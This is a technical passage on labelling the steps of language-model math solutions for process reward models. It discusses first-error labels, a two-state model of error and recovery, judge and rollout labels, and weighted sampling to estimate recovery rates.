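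Another experiment shows how much knowing the position of the first error improves accuracy. Without L_z, the model learned only from final answers, and best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 44.8% from taking the most common answer. Using L_z on 10% of the available data raised accuracy to 47.6%, and using it on half raised accuracy to 55.0%. Zhang and colleagues kept L_W in every version, so their results don't show whether L_W helps once L_z is present.

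### Why first-error labels cannot reveal the recovery rate

To describe recovery, we need a model in which a solution can leave the error state. The simplest is a chain with two states, sound and in error. At each step, a sound solution goes wrong with probability h, and a solution in error becomes sound again with probability r.

| State before the step | Probability of being sound after it | Probability of being in error after it |
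|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 − h | h |
| In error | r | 1 − r |

Every solution starts sound. With full labels, the likelihood is

(1 − h)^a × h^b × r^c × (1 − r)^d,

where a is the number of steps that stay sound, b the number that go wrong, c the number that recover and d the number that stay in error. The last two factors come only from steps taken after an error. First-error labels stop when a solution first goes wrong, so c and d are both zero and those factors equal 1. In the 100-solution example this leaves h^60 × (1 − h)^640, the same expression as before, with no r in it.

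Any two values of r give exactly the same probability to every possible set of first-error labels, so no method of estimation can choose between them, however large the dataset. If our initial beliefs about r don't depend on h, the labels won't change them. Letting r depend on the problem, the kind of mistake or the time since it happened doesn't help, because the labels still stop before r enters the calculation.

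Labels that mark every step after the first error as negative make the recovery rate r look close to zero if they are read as judgments of single steps, which is worse than leaving r undetermined. Read that way, they add 300 steps to the example that stay in error and none that recover, which multiplies the likelihood by (1 − r)^300. This factor is largest at r = 0. Even at a recovery rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no recoveries in 300 steps is only about 5%, so the data would seem to rule out any higher rate. The estimate looks this precise only because a script filled in the labels for those 300 steps.

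### What final answers can add

Outcome labels contain some information about r, because a solution that has made an error is more likely to end with the right answer if recovery is common. Let q(n) be the chance that a solution now in error is sound n steps later. It can be sound after the next step either by being sound already and avoiding a new error, or by recovering, so

q(n + 1) = (1 − h) × q(n) + r × (1 − q(n)), with q(0) = 0.

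Solving this gives

q(n) = r/(h + r) × (1 − (1 − h − r)^n).

Suppose a model has just made its first error with five steps left, and that whenever its reasoning is sound, the next step has a 10% chance of introducing an error (h = 0.1). Its chance of ending with sound reasoning is 69% if it has a 30% chance of recovering at each step (r = 0.3), but 19% if that chance is 5% (r = 0.05). First-error labels are equally consistent with both recovery rates, but a small number of final answers would be enough to tell them apart.

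Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the same recurrence to whole answers. They had a model answer a question, then repeatedly asked it again, showing it only its latest answer each time. They used rates measured in a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely followed the observed curves across eight models and eight datasets. However, constant rates are less likely within one solution, where the model can see everything it has written so far.

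The formula can also estimate the recovery rate from final answers. In the 100-solution example, twelve of the sixty flawed solutions reached the right answer, each with five steps left after its error. If all twelve ended sound, q(5) is 20% and, with h at 8.6%, the recovery rate is about 5.3% per step. If six of the twelve were right by luck, the rate is about 2.5%, and if all twelve were, it could be zero. The final answers narrow the range a great deal, but the estimate within that range depends on how many of the twelve we assume were lucky.

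Totals can leave a similar gap when nobody records which answers changed. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 problems right before revising its answers and 183 after. The loss of eight is consistent with no corrections and eight new mistakes, or with nine corrections and seventeen new mistakes, so the correction rate among the nine wrong answers could be anything from 0% to 100%. In a second procedure, the model revised only wrong answers. It could not make new mistakes on right answers, so a rise from 191 to 195 meant exactly four corrections. In the two-state chain, the estimate of h from first-error labels supplies the information about new mistakes that the totals lack, but only if the following assumptions hold.

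- The rates h and r are the same at every step, and a solution that has recovered is no more likely to go wrong again than one that never erred.
- The rates are the same for every problem and setting, or the developer estimates them separately. In an experiment in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, described below, the recovery rate differed between models.
- The model can repair its errors. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) includes a cipher task in which one wrong edit early on spoils every later step, however well the model reasons afterwards. For that task r is zero by design.
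- A right answer means that the reasoning ended sound. Multiple-choice questions make this assumption especially weak.
- Recovery does not change the number of steps left. Real corrections often make a solution longer.
- The final answer did not affect which solutions entered the dataset.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) shows how much luck can help models correct their answers to multiple-choice questions. Five models were told when their answer to a four-choice question was wrong, but not which answer was right. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would "recover" 33.3% of the time without reasoning any better.

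Violating the last assumption on the list can remove all evidence of self-correction from the data. Suppose r is 0.3 and a developer keeps only solutions with wrong answers. About 41 of the sixty flawed solutions end sound and are dropped, and the other 19 end in error. If r is 0.05, about 11 are dropped and the other 49 end in error. Either way, none of the remaining solutions end sound, so the formula gives r = 0. PRM800K's bias toward wrong answers has this effect.

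Labelling the remaining steps of those solutions would only partly fix the estimate. With h = 0.1, a true r of 0.3 and five steps left, just 21% of the solutions that end in error would show a recovery at the first step after the mistake, and none would show one at the final step.

### Whether the hazard changes after an error

The formula for q(n) uses the same h before and after an error, but first-error labels measure h only before the error. Experiments with language models give good reason to doubt that h is the same afterward.

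Many analyses of long tasks assume that a model is equally likely to make an error at every step and never recovers from one. Under those assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that a model with step accuracy p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success probability s. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would have an even chance of finishing 69 steps. To test whether accuracy stays constant, they gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to look up one new word per turn and keep a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong, which separated new errors from the effects of old ones.

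To find out whether past mistakes cause new ones, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models stayed more accurate over long conversations when the history was error-free, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of text will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

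Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This result may not apply to the solutions that a PRM scores. The models' earlier reasoning was removed from the history between turns, and Sinha and colleagues saw that the models did not refer back to their previous answers. Within a single solution, the faulty step stays in the context, and the model usually has to build on it.

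Training also changes how models respond to an error in their own reasoning. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a model before reinforcement learning wrote "Wait" after 47.1% of partial solutions with a planted error and 19.9% of those without one. After reinforcement learning, it did so 73.7% and 25.4% of the time. A model can write "Wait" without recovering, but a recovery rate estimated on one version of a model may be out of date after further training.

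Another debate concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured how agents' success rates fall as tasks take longer for humans. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that assuming a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human explained the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under that assumption, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

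A constant hazard of failure doesn't show whether an agent repairs its mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 10% of minutes and immediately repairs half of its mistakes fails at a constant 5% per minute, and so does an agent that makes half as many mistakes and repairs none. Transcripts can provide evidence of recovery. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read transcripts of 31 failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 failed runs of a later model, and judged that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

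Ord has since changed position. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that the hazard probably falls as a task continues. But the hazard can also fall across many tasks when it is constant within each one. If half of all problems have a hazard of 2% per step and the other half 30%, the combined hazard is 16% at step 1 and only 3.3% at step 10, because by then most of the solutions still free of errors are to the 2% problems. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

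Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a hazard that rises within each task can be ruled out with data on individual steps, but not with the curves Ord and others fitted. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of 24 or 48 calculations, each using the previous result. The first 24 calculations were the same in both versions. The model got all the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In the long version, the share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second half had been no riskier than the first.

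Zhao's results concern first errors, so they don't directly show what happens after one. They do show that even the hazard measured by first-error labels can depend on task length, and that an estimate from short problems may be too low for long ones. In a follow-up experiment, most of the difference between the two versions came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

For a developer using the formula, the direct evidence on how often models err again after a first error matters most. Suppose the recovery rate r is 0.3 and the hazard h doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 after the first error. With five steps left, a flawed solution then has a 58% chance of ending sound, rather than the 69% it would have if h had stayed at 0.1. A developer who saw 58% of flawed solutions end sound but kept h at 0.1 would underestimate the model's recovery rate, putting r at about 0.22.

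## Deciding whether and how to label steps after an error

A developer who pays for new labels can have the steps after the first error labeled too. Many researchers choose not to, and cost is only one of their reasons.

### The case for stopping

Once a solution contains an error, calling a later step "correct" can mean that it follows from the previous steps or that it helps solve the original problem. In an example from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model simplifying a logical expression drops some parentheses in step 2, which changes the order of operations. Steps 5 and 7 are valid for the altered expression, but they don't help to evaluate the original one. The researchers saw no clear way to label such steps, so they discarded everything after the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls the correctness of later steps ill-defined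 for the same reason.

In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce a reinforcement learning method that splits each failed solution at its first mistake. They argue that later steps also carry little information, by analogy with vacuous implication in formal logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, regardless of B. If a model is reasoning from a false premise, they suggest, there is little to learn from judging what it writes next. They present this as motivation for their method, not as a proof.

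Both arguments have some force for step 4 of the 17 × 24 + 13 solution, where the model adds the mistaken 58 to 340 and gets 398. The addition is valid but the conclusion is false, so a labeller needs a convention for which of them determines the step's label.

Neither argument applies from step 5 onward. In step 5, the model writes that 17 × 4 is 68, not 58, which anyone can check without relying on step 3. In step 6, it adds 340 and 68, which are both right. Steps 5 to 8 are true and validly derived, so they are correct in both senses, and none of them has a false premise.

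The analogy with logic is too broad even for step 4. "If 17 × 4 is 58, then 17 × 24 is 500" is also vacuously true, but a reader can easily see that 340 + 58 is 398, not 500. If the model had written 340 + 58 = 408, a second mistake would have cancelled the first, and a label could have recorded that. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also limits its main argument to reasoning without self-correction, and accepts in an appendix that a later step may repair an earlier one.

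The practical arguments for stopping are better. If a PRM only has to report whether the solution so far contains an error, the answer after the first error is always yes, so nobody needs to read on. Labelling every step would also roughly triple the work for the failed solutions that Liu and colleagues analysed, where 34% of the steps came before the first error.

Stopping at the first error also saves computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It samples rollouts from the middle of a solution, uses them to decide which half contains the error, and repeats the test on that half. A 16-step solution needs about 4 tests instead of 16. Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million labels this way. They justify the cutoff by citing Lightman and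 colleagues, who did not compare it with labeling past the first error.

However, labelling is still ambiguous when it stops early, because judges also disagree about where the first error is. Han and colleagues gave three models a correct reference solution and asked them to find the first mistake in failed solutions. The best judge, an unnamed state-of-the-art model, came within one sentence of a human expert's choice 80% of the time, and Qwen3-32B did so 57% of the time.

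### Steps that build on an error

Some benchmarks already have human labels for the steps after an error. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers open-ended frontier mathematics, uses them to test whether a verifier can find the first error and whether it can judge every step. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. For each section of a solution, people recorded whether it contained an error, whether it helped to reach the right answer, whether it tried a new strategy, and whether it contained reflection and, if so, whether the reflection was correct. With separate tags, labellers don't have to reduce all of this to a single verdict of right or wrong.

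Labellers still need a convention for steps like step 4. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses "native error" for a mistake made within a step and "accumulation error" for a valid step with a false premise. In the worked example, step 3 is a native error and step 4 is an accumulation error. To tell them apart, a labeller first lists the earlier steps that each step relies on.

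An example from *Graph of Verification* (2025), a method that checks each conclusion against its own premises, shows why it is useful to distinguish native errors from accumulation errors. A person starts in 1st place, falls back 5 places, moves ahead 2, falls behind 3 and jumps ahead 1. The model's solution puts the person in 6th, 8th, 11th and then 12th place. The 8th place is a native error, since moving ahead 2 from 6th leads to 4th. The 11th place follows from 8th, so it is an accumulation error. The 12th place is a new native error, because the model again counts in the wrong direction. A first-error labeller would stop at 8th place and not record that the model repeated its mistake.

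*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step that only restates the current reasoning as correct, even after an error. If a step uses the error to advance the argument, the benchmark marks it incorrect and gives it the original mistake's error type. For example, if a model wrongly reports a dog bark and later picks an answer because of it, the later step is a propagated error about what the recording contains.

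### The propagation and cessation rules

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang and colleagues use two rules to label steps after an error. Under error propagation, a step is incorrect if it builds on the error and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or introduces a new, error-free approach. In the worked example, step 4 is incorrect under the first rule, and step 5 is correct under the second.

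A language model judge receives the problem, the correct answer and the solution divided into steps, and labels each step 0 or 1 with a short reason. It scores the last step by whether the answer matches the correct one. Yang and colleagues wanted each step to be a complete unit of reasoning, but splitting long solutions at blank lines would have produced too many fragments. So they had language models redivide about 2,000 solutions by meaning, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them to write in such steps.

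One of their labelled solutions takes 11 steps to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5 the model calculates Briana's speed as 4 ÷ 2.5 = 0.625, when it should be 1.6. In step 6 it ranks the runners using that figure, and in steps 7 and 8 it "double-checks" the ranking and confirms it. In step 9 it notices that 4 ÷ 2.5 cannot be less than 1, and goes on to give the right answer. The judge, OpenAI's o1, marked steps 5 to 8 wrong and the other seven right. First-error labels would have ended at step 5, leaving out two failed checks and a successful one.

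The labels depend heavily on the judge. Yang and colleagues had people with university degrees review each judge's work, accepting a label only if both the score and the reason were sound. They accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The reviewers saw the judge's verdict before forming their own, which probably made them more lenient. But they also rejected correct scores that had poor reasons, so the weaker judges' scores may have been better than these figures suggest. All three models are now old, so a developer should test a current one on a few hundred hand-labelled steps, including steps after errors.

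The rules also leave some cases open.

- A step may neither use the error nor correct it. In the greatest-common-factor record from PRM800K, the model factorises 200,000 wrongly and then factorises 20! correctly. The published propagation rule covers only steps that build on the error, but the prompt given to the judge gives a 0 to any step after an error that offers no correction or new idea. Under the prompt, the true steps about 20! are wrong.
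- Read literally, the prompt would also give a 0 to ordinary steps after a correction, since an error still lies somewhere before them. In the running example, o1 sensibly marked steps 10 and 11 right. A weaker judge may not, so the prompt should say that the rule lapses once the model has repaired the error.
- One step can contain both sound and unsound work. Step 6 of the running example has three reasonable speed calculations and a false ranking, and gets a single 0.
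- The judge needs the correct answer. Han and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether 100 solutions were right. It agreed with an automatic checker on 91 when it had a correct reference solution, but on only 60 when the reference was wrong.

### Judging only the reasoning still in force

An appendix to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* instead proposes removing whatever the model has withdrawn and judging what remains. It represents the reasoning at each point as a graph. Each node is a premise, an intermediate conclusion or the final answer, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second follows from the first. The graph contains an error if any node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes that lead to it.

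Without self-correction, the model only adds nodes to the graph, so an error stays there permanently. A model that corrects itself can also delete nodes. In the worked example, the graph after step 4 contains 340, 58 and 398. In step 5 the model replaces 58 with 68, so 398 has to be deleted too. The graph is free of errors again and stays that way as the model adds 408 and 421.

A program would score a step by writing out the current graph as an ordinary solution with no backtracking and passing it to a PRM that estimates the probability of an error. If the estimate falls from one step to the next, the model has improved its reasoning, and if it rises, the model has introduced an error or made one worse. The written-out solution never contains a withdrawn mistake, so the PRM needs no labels on steps after an error, and a developer could keep using one trained on first-error labels.

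The appendix describes this only as a conceptual extension that "could in principle be applied", and the paper reports no experiment on it. The hard part is building the graph. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) includes a prompt that could help by having GPT-5 list the earlier steps that each new step directly relies on. If a program has such a list and is told that the model has withdrawn 58, it can find 398 and delete it as well.

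Withdrawn steps are easiest to identify when the model marks its corrections. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to write three types of step: ordinary steps, steps that report an error in the previous step, and corrected steps that replace the faulty one. This format suits a model that catches an error immediately. In the worked example, the model notices the error two steps late, so a program would also need the list of premises.

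Silent repairs are harder. If the model wrote "340 + 68 = 408" after step 4, the program would have to infer that the model had abandoned 58. A language model doing this job might also correct mistakes that the original model never withdrew, and the PRM would then be scoring the corrected version. Before trying the method, a developer should compare its graphs with ones made by hand, on solutions with silent repairs as well as explicit ones.

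### Labels from rollouts

Rollout labels don't need a human reader or a judge, and they come in two forms. A soft label is the share of rollouts from a step that reach the right answer. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one rollout does. Luo and colleagues consider the hard label the proper test of a partial solution, leaving aside rollouts that reach the right answer by mistake.

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that these labels estimate a value function, the chance that a particular model will finish correctly from this point, rather than correctness. Feng and colleagues treat human labels as a separate measure of whether the solution so far can still lead to a right answer. That definition fails when models correct themselves. The worked example reaches 421 after the slip in step 3,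 so step 3 would count as correct.

Hard labels have the same weakness, and extra sampling makes it worse. Suppose a model repairs the 58 in one rollout out of five. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts reaches 421 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so step 3 will usually get the label "correct". With sixteen rollouts the chance is 97%. If one rollout from the middle of a solution repairs an earlier error, OmegaPRM's binary search also wrongly treats the first half as sound and looks for the error in the second.

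Soft labels preserve more information. In this example, the label would be about 20% at step 3 and close to 100% at step 5, once the model wrote the correction. The jump records the recovery, which a first-error label cannot do. But a correct step in a problem the model rarely solves could also have a label of 20%, so a developer can't tell from the label alone whether the step is wrong.

The labels also depend on which model writes the rollouts. Yang and colleagues labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions twice, using one model based on Qwen2.5-7B and another based on Llama 3.1 8B. The two hard labels agreed on 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. That is only 11 points above the 68% agreement expected if each model had marked 80% of steps correct at random. The disagreement is noise for anyone who wants to know whether a step is correct, but anyone estimating a particular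 model's chance of success would expect it and can use that model for the rollouts.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues sampled eight for each of nearly a million steps, which took about 23,040 hours on A100 GPUs, or about 83 seconds per step. They say that using a judge, which reads each solution once, was much faster, but they give no figure.

### Filtering out repaired rollouts

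*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats a success that depends on self-correction as label noise. A language model judge changes such successes to failures for the repaired step, and the program then computes the hard label as usual.

A judge that catches nine repairs in ten cuts the share of rollouts that wrongly count in favour of step 3 from 20% to 2%, and the chance that at least one of eight rollouts does so from 83% to 15%. Silent repairs still get through, because the filter looks for explicit ones.

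The researchers compared filtered and unfiltered labels with human labels from PRM800K, using seven models to write the rollouts and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. The filter raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by 3.3 to 16.4 points. Accuracy rose less, from 61–67% to 67–69%, so almost a third of the labels still disagreed with the human labels. Some of the remaining errors occur when a correct step is labeled wrong because the model failed to finish from it, and the filter can't fix those.

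The filter helped more once the researchers trained PRMs on the labels. On ProcessBench, average F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with the same 128,000 solutions. In one solution, a model treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on unfiltered labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on filtered labels gave it 42.6. When the PRMs were used to choose the best of eight solutions, the filter raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 71.5% to 74.7%. But taking the most common answer, which needs no PRM, was more accurate, at 75.8%.

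PRM800K and ProcessBench both stop at the first error, so these tests show that the filter helps a PRM find first errors, but not how well the filter labels the steps after them. In principle, it should label them fairly well. It withholds credit from the step that needed repair, but the step that makes the repair keeps its credit because later steps don't need to revise it.

The table shows what each method would record for the worked example, assuming a competent judge and a model that repairs the slip in some of its rollouts. The last row is for a true step, like the factorisation of 20!, that doesn't use an earlier error the model has yet to correct.

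| Step | Propagation and cessation rules | Reasoning still in force | Hard rollout labels | Filtered rollout labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: the products are 340 and 58 | wrong | contains an error | right | wrong |
| 4: 17 × 24 is 398 | wrong | contains an error | right | wrong |
| 5: 17 × 4 is 68, not 58 | right | no error | right | right |
| 6 to 8: 408, then 421 | right | no error | right | right |
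| A true step unrelated to a standing error | depends on the wording | contains an error | right if a rollout repairs the error | right if a rollout repairs the error |

Filtered labels mark the unrelated step as correct because the rollout repairs a different step. The graph still contains an error at that point, but the PRM's estimate should barely change, which would show that the new step did no harm.

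### Do the extra labels make a better PRM?

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether labels after the first error are worth having. They trained one PRM on full labels and a second on the same solutions with labels truncated at the first error. The second PRM had fewer labels, so they trained a third on truncated labels from enough additional solutions to match the first PRM's label count. Each PRM then chose among N solutions to every problem in MATH500 and AIME 2024. The table gives the number of problems for which each PRM chose a correct solution.

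| N | MATH500 (of 500): first-error | MATH500: first-error, topped up | MATH500: full | AIME 2024 (of 30): first-error | AIME 2024: first-error, topped up | AIME 2024: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 382 | 385 | 393 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 387 | 394 | 388 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 32 | 388 | 396 | 393 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 64 | 390 | 396 | 396 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

With N = 64, the scores on MATH500 are 78.0% for first-error labels, 79.2% for the topped-up set and 79.2% for full labels. On AIME 2024, they are 20.0%, 16.7% and 23.3%, in the same order.

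These differences are too small to distinguish the three kinds of training data. The full-label PRM's six-problem lead on MATH500 would pass the usual 5% significance test only if the two PRMs did equally well on every other problem. On AIME 2024, a lead of one or two problems out of 30 could easily be luck. Full labels lead there at every N, but the four rows use the same 30 problems, so they are not four independent results.

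One of the MATH500 figures may also be wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues report 78.6% at N = 64 for what appears to be the same full-label PRM, since its other three scores are identical. If 78.6% is right, full labels lead to three fewer solved problems than the topped-up set.

A label after the first error seems to be worth about as much as a label from a new solution, at least for choosing among finished solutions. The choice between them then depends on who does the labelling. A model that judges a whole solution in one pass produces the later labels at little extra cost, whereas a person has to be paid to read every additional step.

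This test also provides little evidence about the tasks for which full labels should matter most. Yang and colleagues did not report how accurately the three PRMs judged corrections. They scored each solution by its last step, which disadvantages the first-error PRMs. In training, those PRMs saw the last step of a flawed solution only if the first error occurred there. A near-tie despite this disadvantage is mildly encouraging for anyone who already has first-error labels.

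The choice between a judge and rollouts made a bigger difference. Yang and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same solutions, which contained nearly a million steps, using hard rollout labels for one and the judge's labels for the other. With N = 64 on MATH500, the PRM trained on the judge's labels scored 78.6% and the other 76.0% when the Qwen-based model wrote the solutions. When the Llama-based model wrote them, the scores were 51.8% and 43.6%, a difference of 41 problems. The judge was a much stronger model than the one that wrote the rollouts, so the gap may be due as much to the labeller as to the method.

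### Choosing labels for a purpose

First-error labels are enough for finding first errors. If human labelers are too expensive, a strong judge with access to the correct answer can supply the labels. A developer who already has rollouts should filter out those in which an error was repaired.

When labels are used to choose among finished solutions, there is no clear evidence that one cutoff works better than another, so the cutoff can be chosen based on cost. It makes sense to keep any labels a judge produces after the first error, but this use alone doesn't justify paying people for them.

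Soft rollout labels are the best choice for guiding a search over partial solutions, because they estimate each one's chance of success, and a solution with a repairable mistake may be worth continuing. Feng and colleagues compared several guides for a model based on Llemma-7B on MATH500. A PRM trained on PRM800K brought no improvement, one trained on another model's rollouts did better, and estimates of the model's own chance of success did best. However, multiplying chances of success across steps penalises long solutions, and it performed poorly in every setting they tried.

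A PRM that has to judge corrections, or reward them in training, needs examples of corrections. Of the methods here, researchers have used only the propagation and cessation rules to train a PRM on such examples at scale. I would add two instructions to the judge's prompt, one for true steps that don't use the error and one for steps that follow a repair.

The graph method may suit a developer who already has a good first-error PRM and a model that marks its corrections, but it needs testing first.

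Measuring how often a model recovers from an error takes far fewer labels than training a PRM, so it is affordable to have people carefully label a random sample of solutions.

For any of these purposes, it helps to record separately whether each step follows from its premises, whether those premises are true, and whether the step withdraws or replaces an earlier one. A script can convert these three judgments into first-error labels, later-steps-negative labels, or full labels under either convention for step 4, but it can't recover those judgments from a single right-or-wrong label.

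## Estimating recovery from a random sample of continued labels

A developer can measure recovery by collecting complete labels for a random sample of flawed solutions and keeping the first-error rule for the rest. When a labeller marks a first error, the labelling software randomly selects whether they stop there or continue to the last step, so that a set share of flawed solutions is labelled in full. Every flawed solution then has some chance of complete labels, which satisfies the positivity condition that first-error labels fail to meet.

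The draw should come after the labeller has marked the error, so that nobody can avoid a long solution by skipping it. The follow-up probability can depend on anything already recorded, such as the solution's length or final answer, as long as it is never zero and the software saves it. It can't depend on a labeller's hunch about how the rest of the solution will turn out.

Medical researchers use the same design, called double sampling, when patients drop out of a study. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covered 165,464 people on HIV treatment in Zambia, including 28,111 whom clinics had lost touch with. The researchers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of the lost patients and learned whether 2,163 of them were alive or dead. Based on clinic records alone, estimated two-year mortality was 1.9%. It rose to 7.0% when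 the researchers weighted the traced patients to represent all the lost ones.

It helps to plan the sample before labelling starts. *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis*, a study of HIV patients in Malawi, compared several corrections for patients lost to follow-up. The corrections lowered estimated survival among women from 91% to between 85% and 89%, depending on the method. According to the study, choosing in advance which patients to trace requires fewer assumptions than adjusting the data later.

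### Weighting the followed solutions

If some solutions are more likely to be sampled than others, a simple average over the sample is misleading. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each sampled solution as one over its probability of being sampled. A solution with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten, standing for itself and nine similar ones that nobody read to the end.

The method comes from survey sampling. Horvitz and Thompson set it out in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). De Waal and Scholtus explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (2023) that Horvitz and Thompson showed a sample drawn with unequal probabilities can still give unbiased estimates if the selection probabilities are known and above zero.

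The proof is short. Among N flawed solutions, let Y_i be 1 if solution i recovers at any point after its first error and 0 if it doesn't. Let π_i be its follow-up probability, and let R_i be 1 if the labeller follows it and 0 otherwise. The estimated share that recovers is

(1/N) × Σ (R_i / π_i) × Y_i.

Only R_i depends on the draw. It equals 1 with probability π_i, so R_i / π_i averages 1 over repeated draws, and the whole expression averages to the true share.

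Statisticians later extended the method to censored data. In *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article*, Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti (2001) trace the general theory to a 1992 chapter by Robins and Rotnitzky and apply it to double sampling. Researchers in most medical studies have to estimate each patient's chance of staying under observation, but a developer who sets the follow-up probabilities knows them.

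Suppose a dataset has 600 flawed solutions, half short and half long. Long ones take more work to read, so the developer labels fewer of them past the first error.

| | Short | Long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Follow-up probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Followed solutions | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Recoveries among them | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 10 | |
| Weighted recoveries | 120 | 30 | 150 |

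The raw recovery rate is 63 ÷ 180, or 35%. The weighted rate is 150 ÷ 600, or 25%. The raw figure is too high because short solutions recover more often and make up five-sixths of the followed sample but only half of the flawed solutions.

A real draw is unlikely to pick exactly 150 and 30. If it picked 36 long solutions, weights of 10 would make them stand for 360, when there are only 300. The developer can fix this by basing the weight on the share actually followed, 36 ÷ 300, which gives about 8.3. Robins and colleagues point out that in large samples, replacing the known probability with this estimate never makes the result less precise and usually makes it more precise.

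### The cost of small follow-up probabilities

The variance of the weighted rate is the sum of a term for each group: the square of the group's share of flawed solutions, times p(1 − p)/n, where p is the group's recovery rate and n is the number followed. In the example this gives

0.5² × (0.4 × 0.6)/150 + 0.5² × (0.1 × 0.9)/30 = 0.00040 + 0.00075 = 0.00115.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 32%. The interval is rough because the 30 long solutions contribute almost two-thirds of the variance and include only three recoveries.

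Smaller follow-up probabilities make the estimate much less precise, as *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* warns for clinical trials. The table changes the follow-up probability only for long solutions.

| Follow-up probability for long solutions | Expected number followed | Weight of each | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 2 | 2.3 points |
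| 0.1 | 30 | 10 | 3.4 points |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 | 4.4 points |
| 0.02 | 6 | 50 | 6.4 points |
| 0.01 | 3 | 100 | 8.9 points |

The last row is worse than it looks because, if 10% of long solutions recover, a sample of three has a 73% chance of containing no recoveries. The estimate would then be 20%, and the formula would give a standard error of only 2 points, because a group with no observed recoveries appears to have no variance. A developer could easily mistake this for a precise result.

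Unequal sampling probabilities can still be worthwhile. Suppose a short solution has 5 steps left after its first error, on average, and a long one has 20. Following 150 short and 30 long solutions requires labelling 1,350 extra steps. Following 90 of each would require 2,250 and only reduce the standard error to 3.0 points.

These calculations treat the solutions as independent, but datasets often have several solutions to the same problem, which tend to succeed or fail together. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) stresses the need to account for such clusters. A simple way to do this is to resample whole problems with all their solutions many times, recalculate the rate each time, and use the standard deviation of those rates as the standard error. This method is called the cluster bootstrap.

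### Recovery and relapse at each step

The share of solutions that recover depends on how many steps they have left, so it doesn't transfer well to longer or shorter solutions. The two-state chain described earlier uses rates per step instead, which we can now estimate from counts in the followed solutions. The labeller's record shows whether each step after the first error began in error or in sound reasoning, and whether the state changed. Suppose the 180 followed solutions give these counts.

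| | Short | Long | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that began in error | 600 | 570 | 6,900 |
| Recoveries in those steps | 60 | 3 | 150 |
| Steps that began sound, after a recovery | 150 | 30 | 600 |
| Relapses in those steps | 15 | 1 | 40 |

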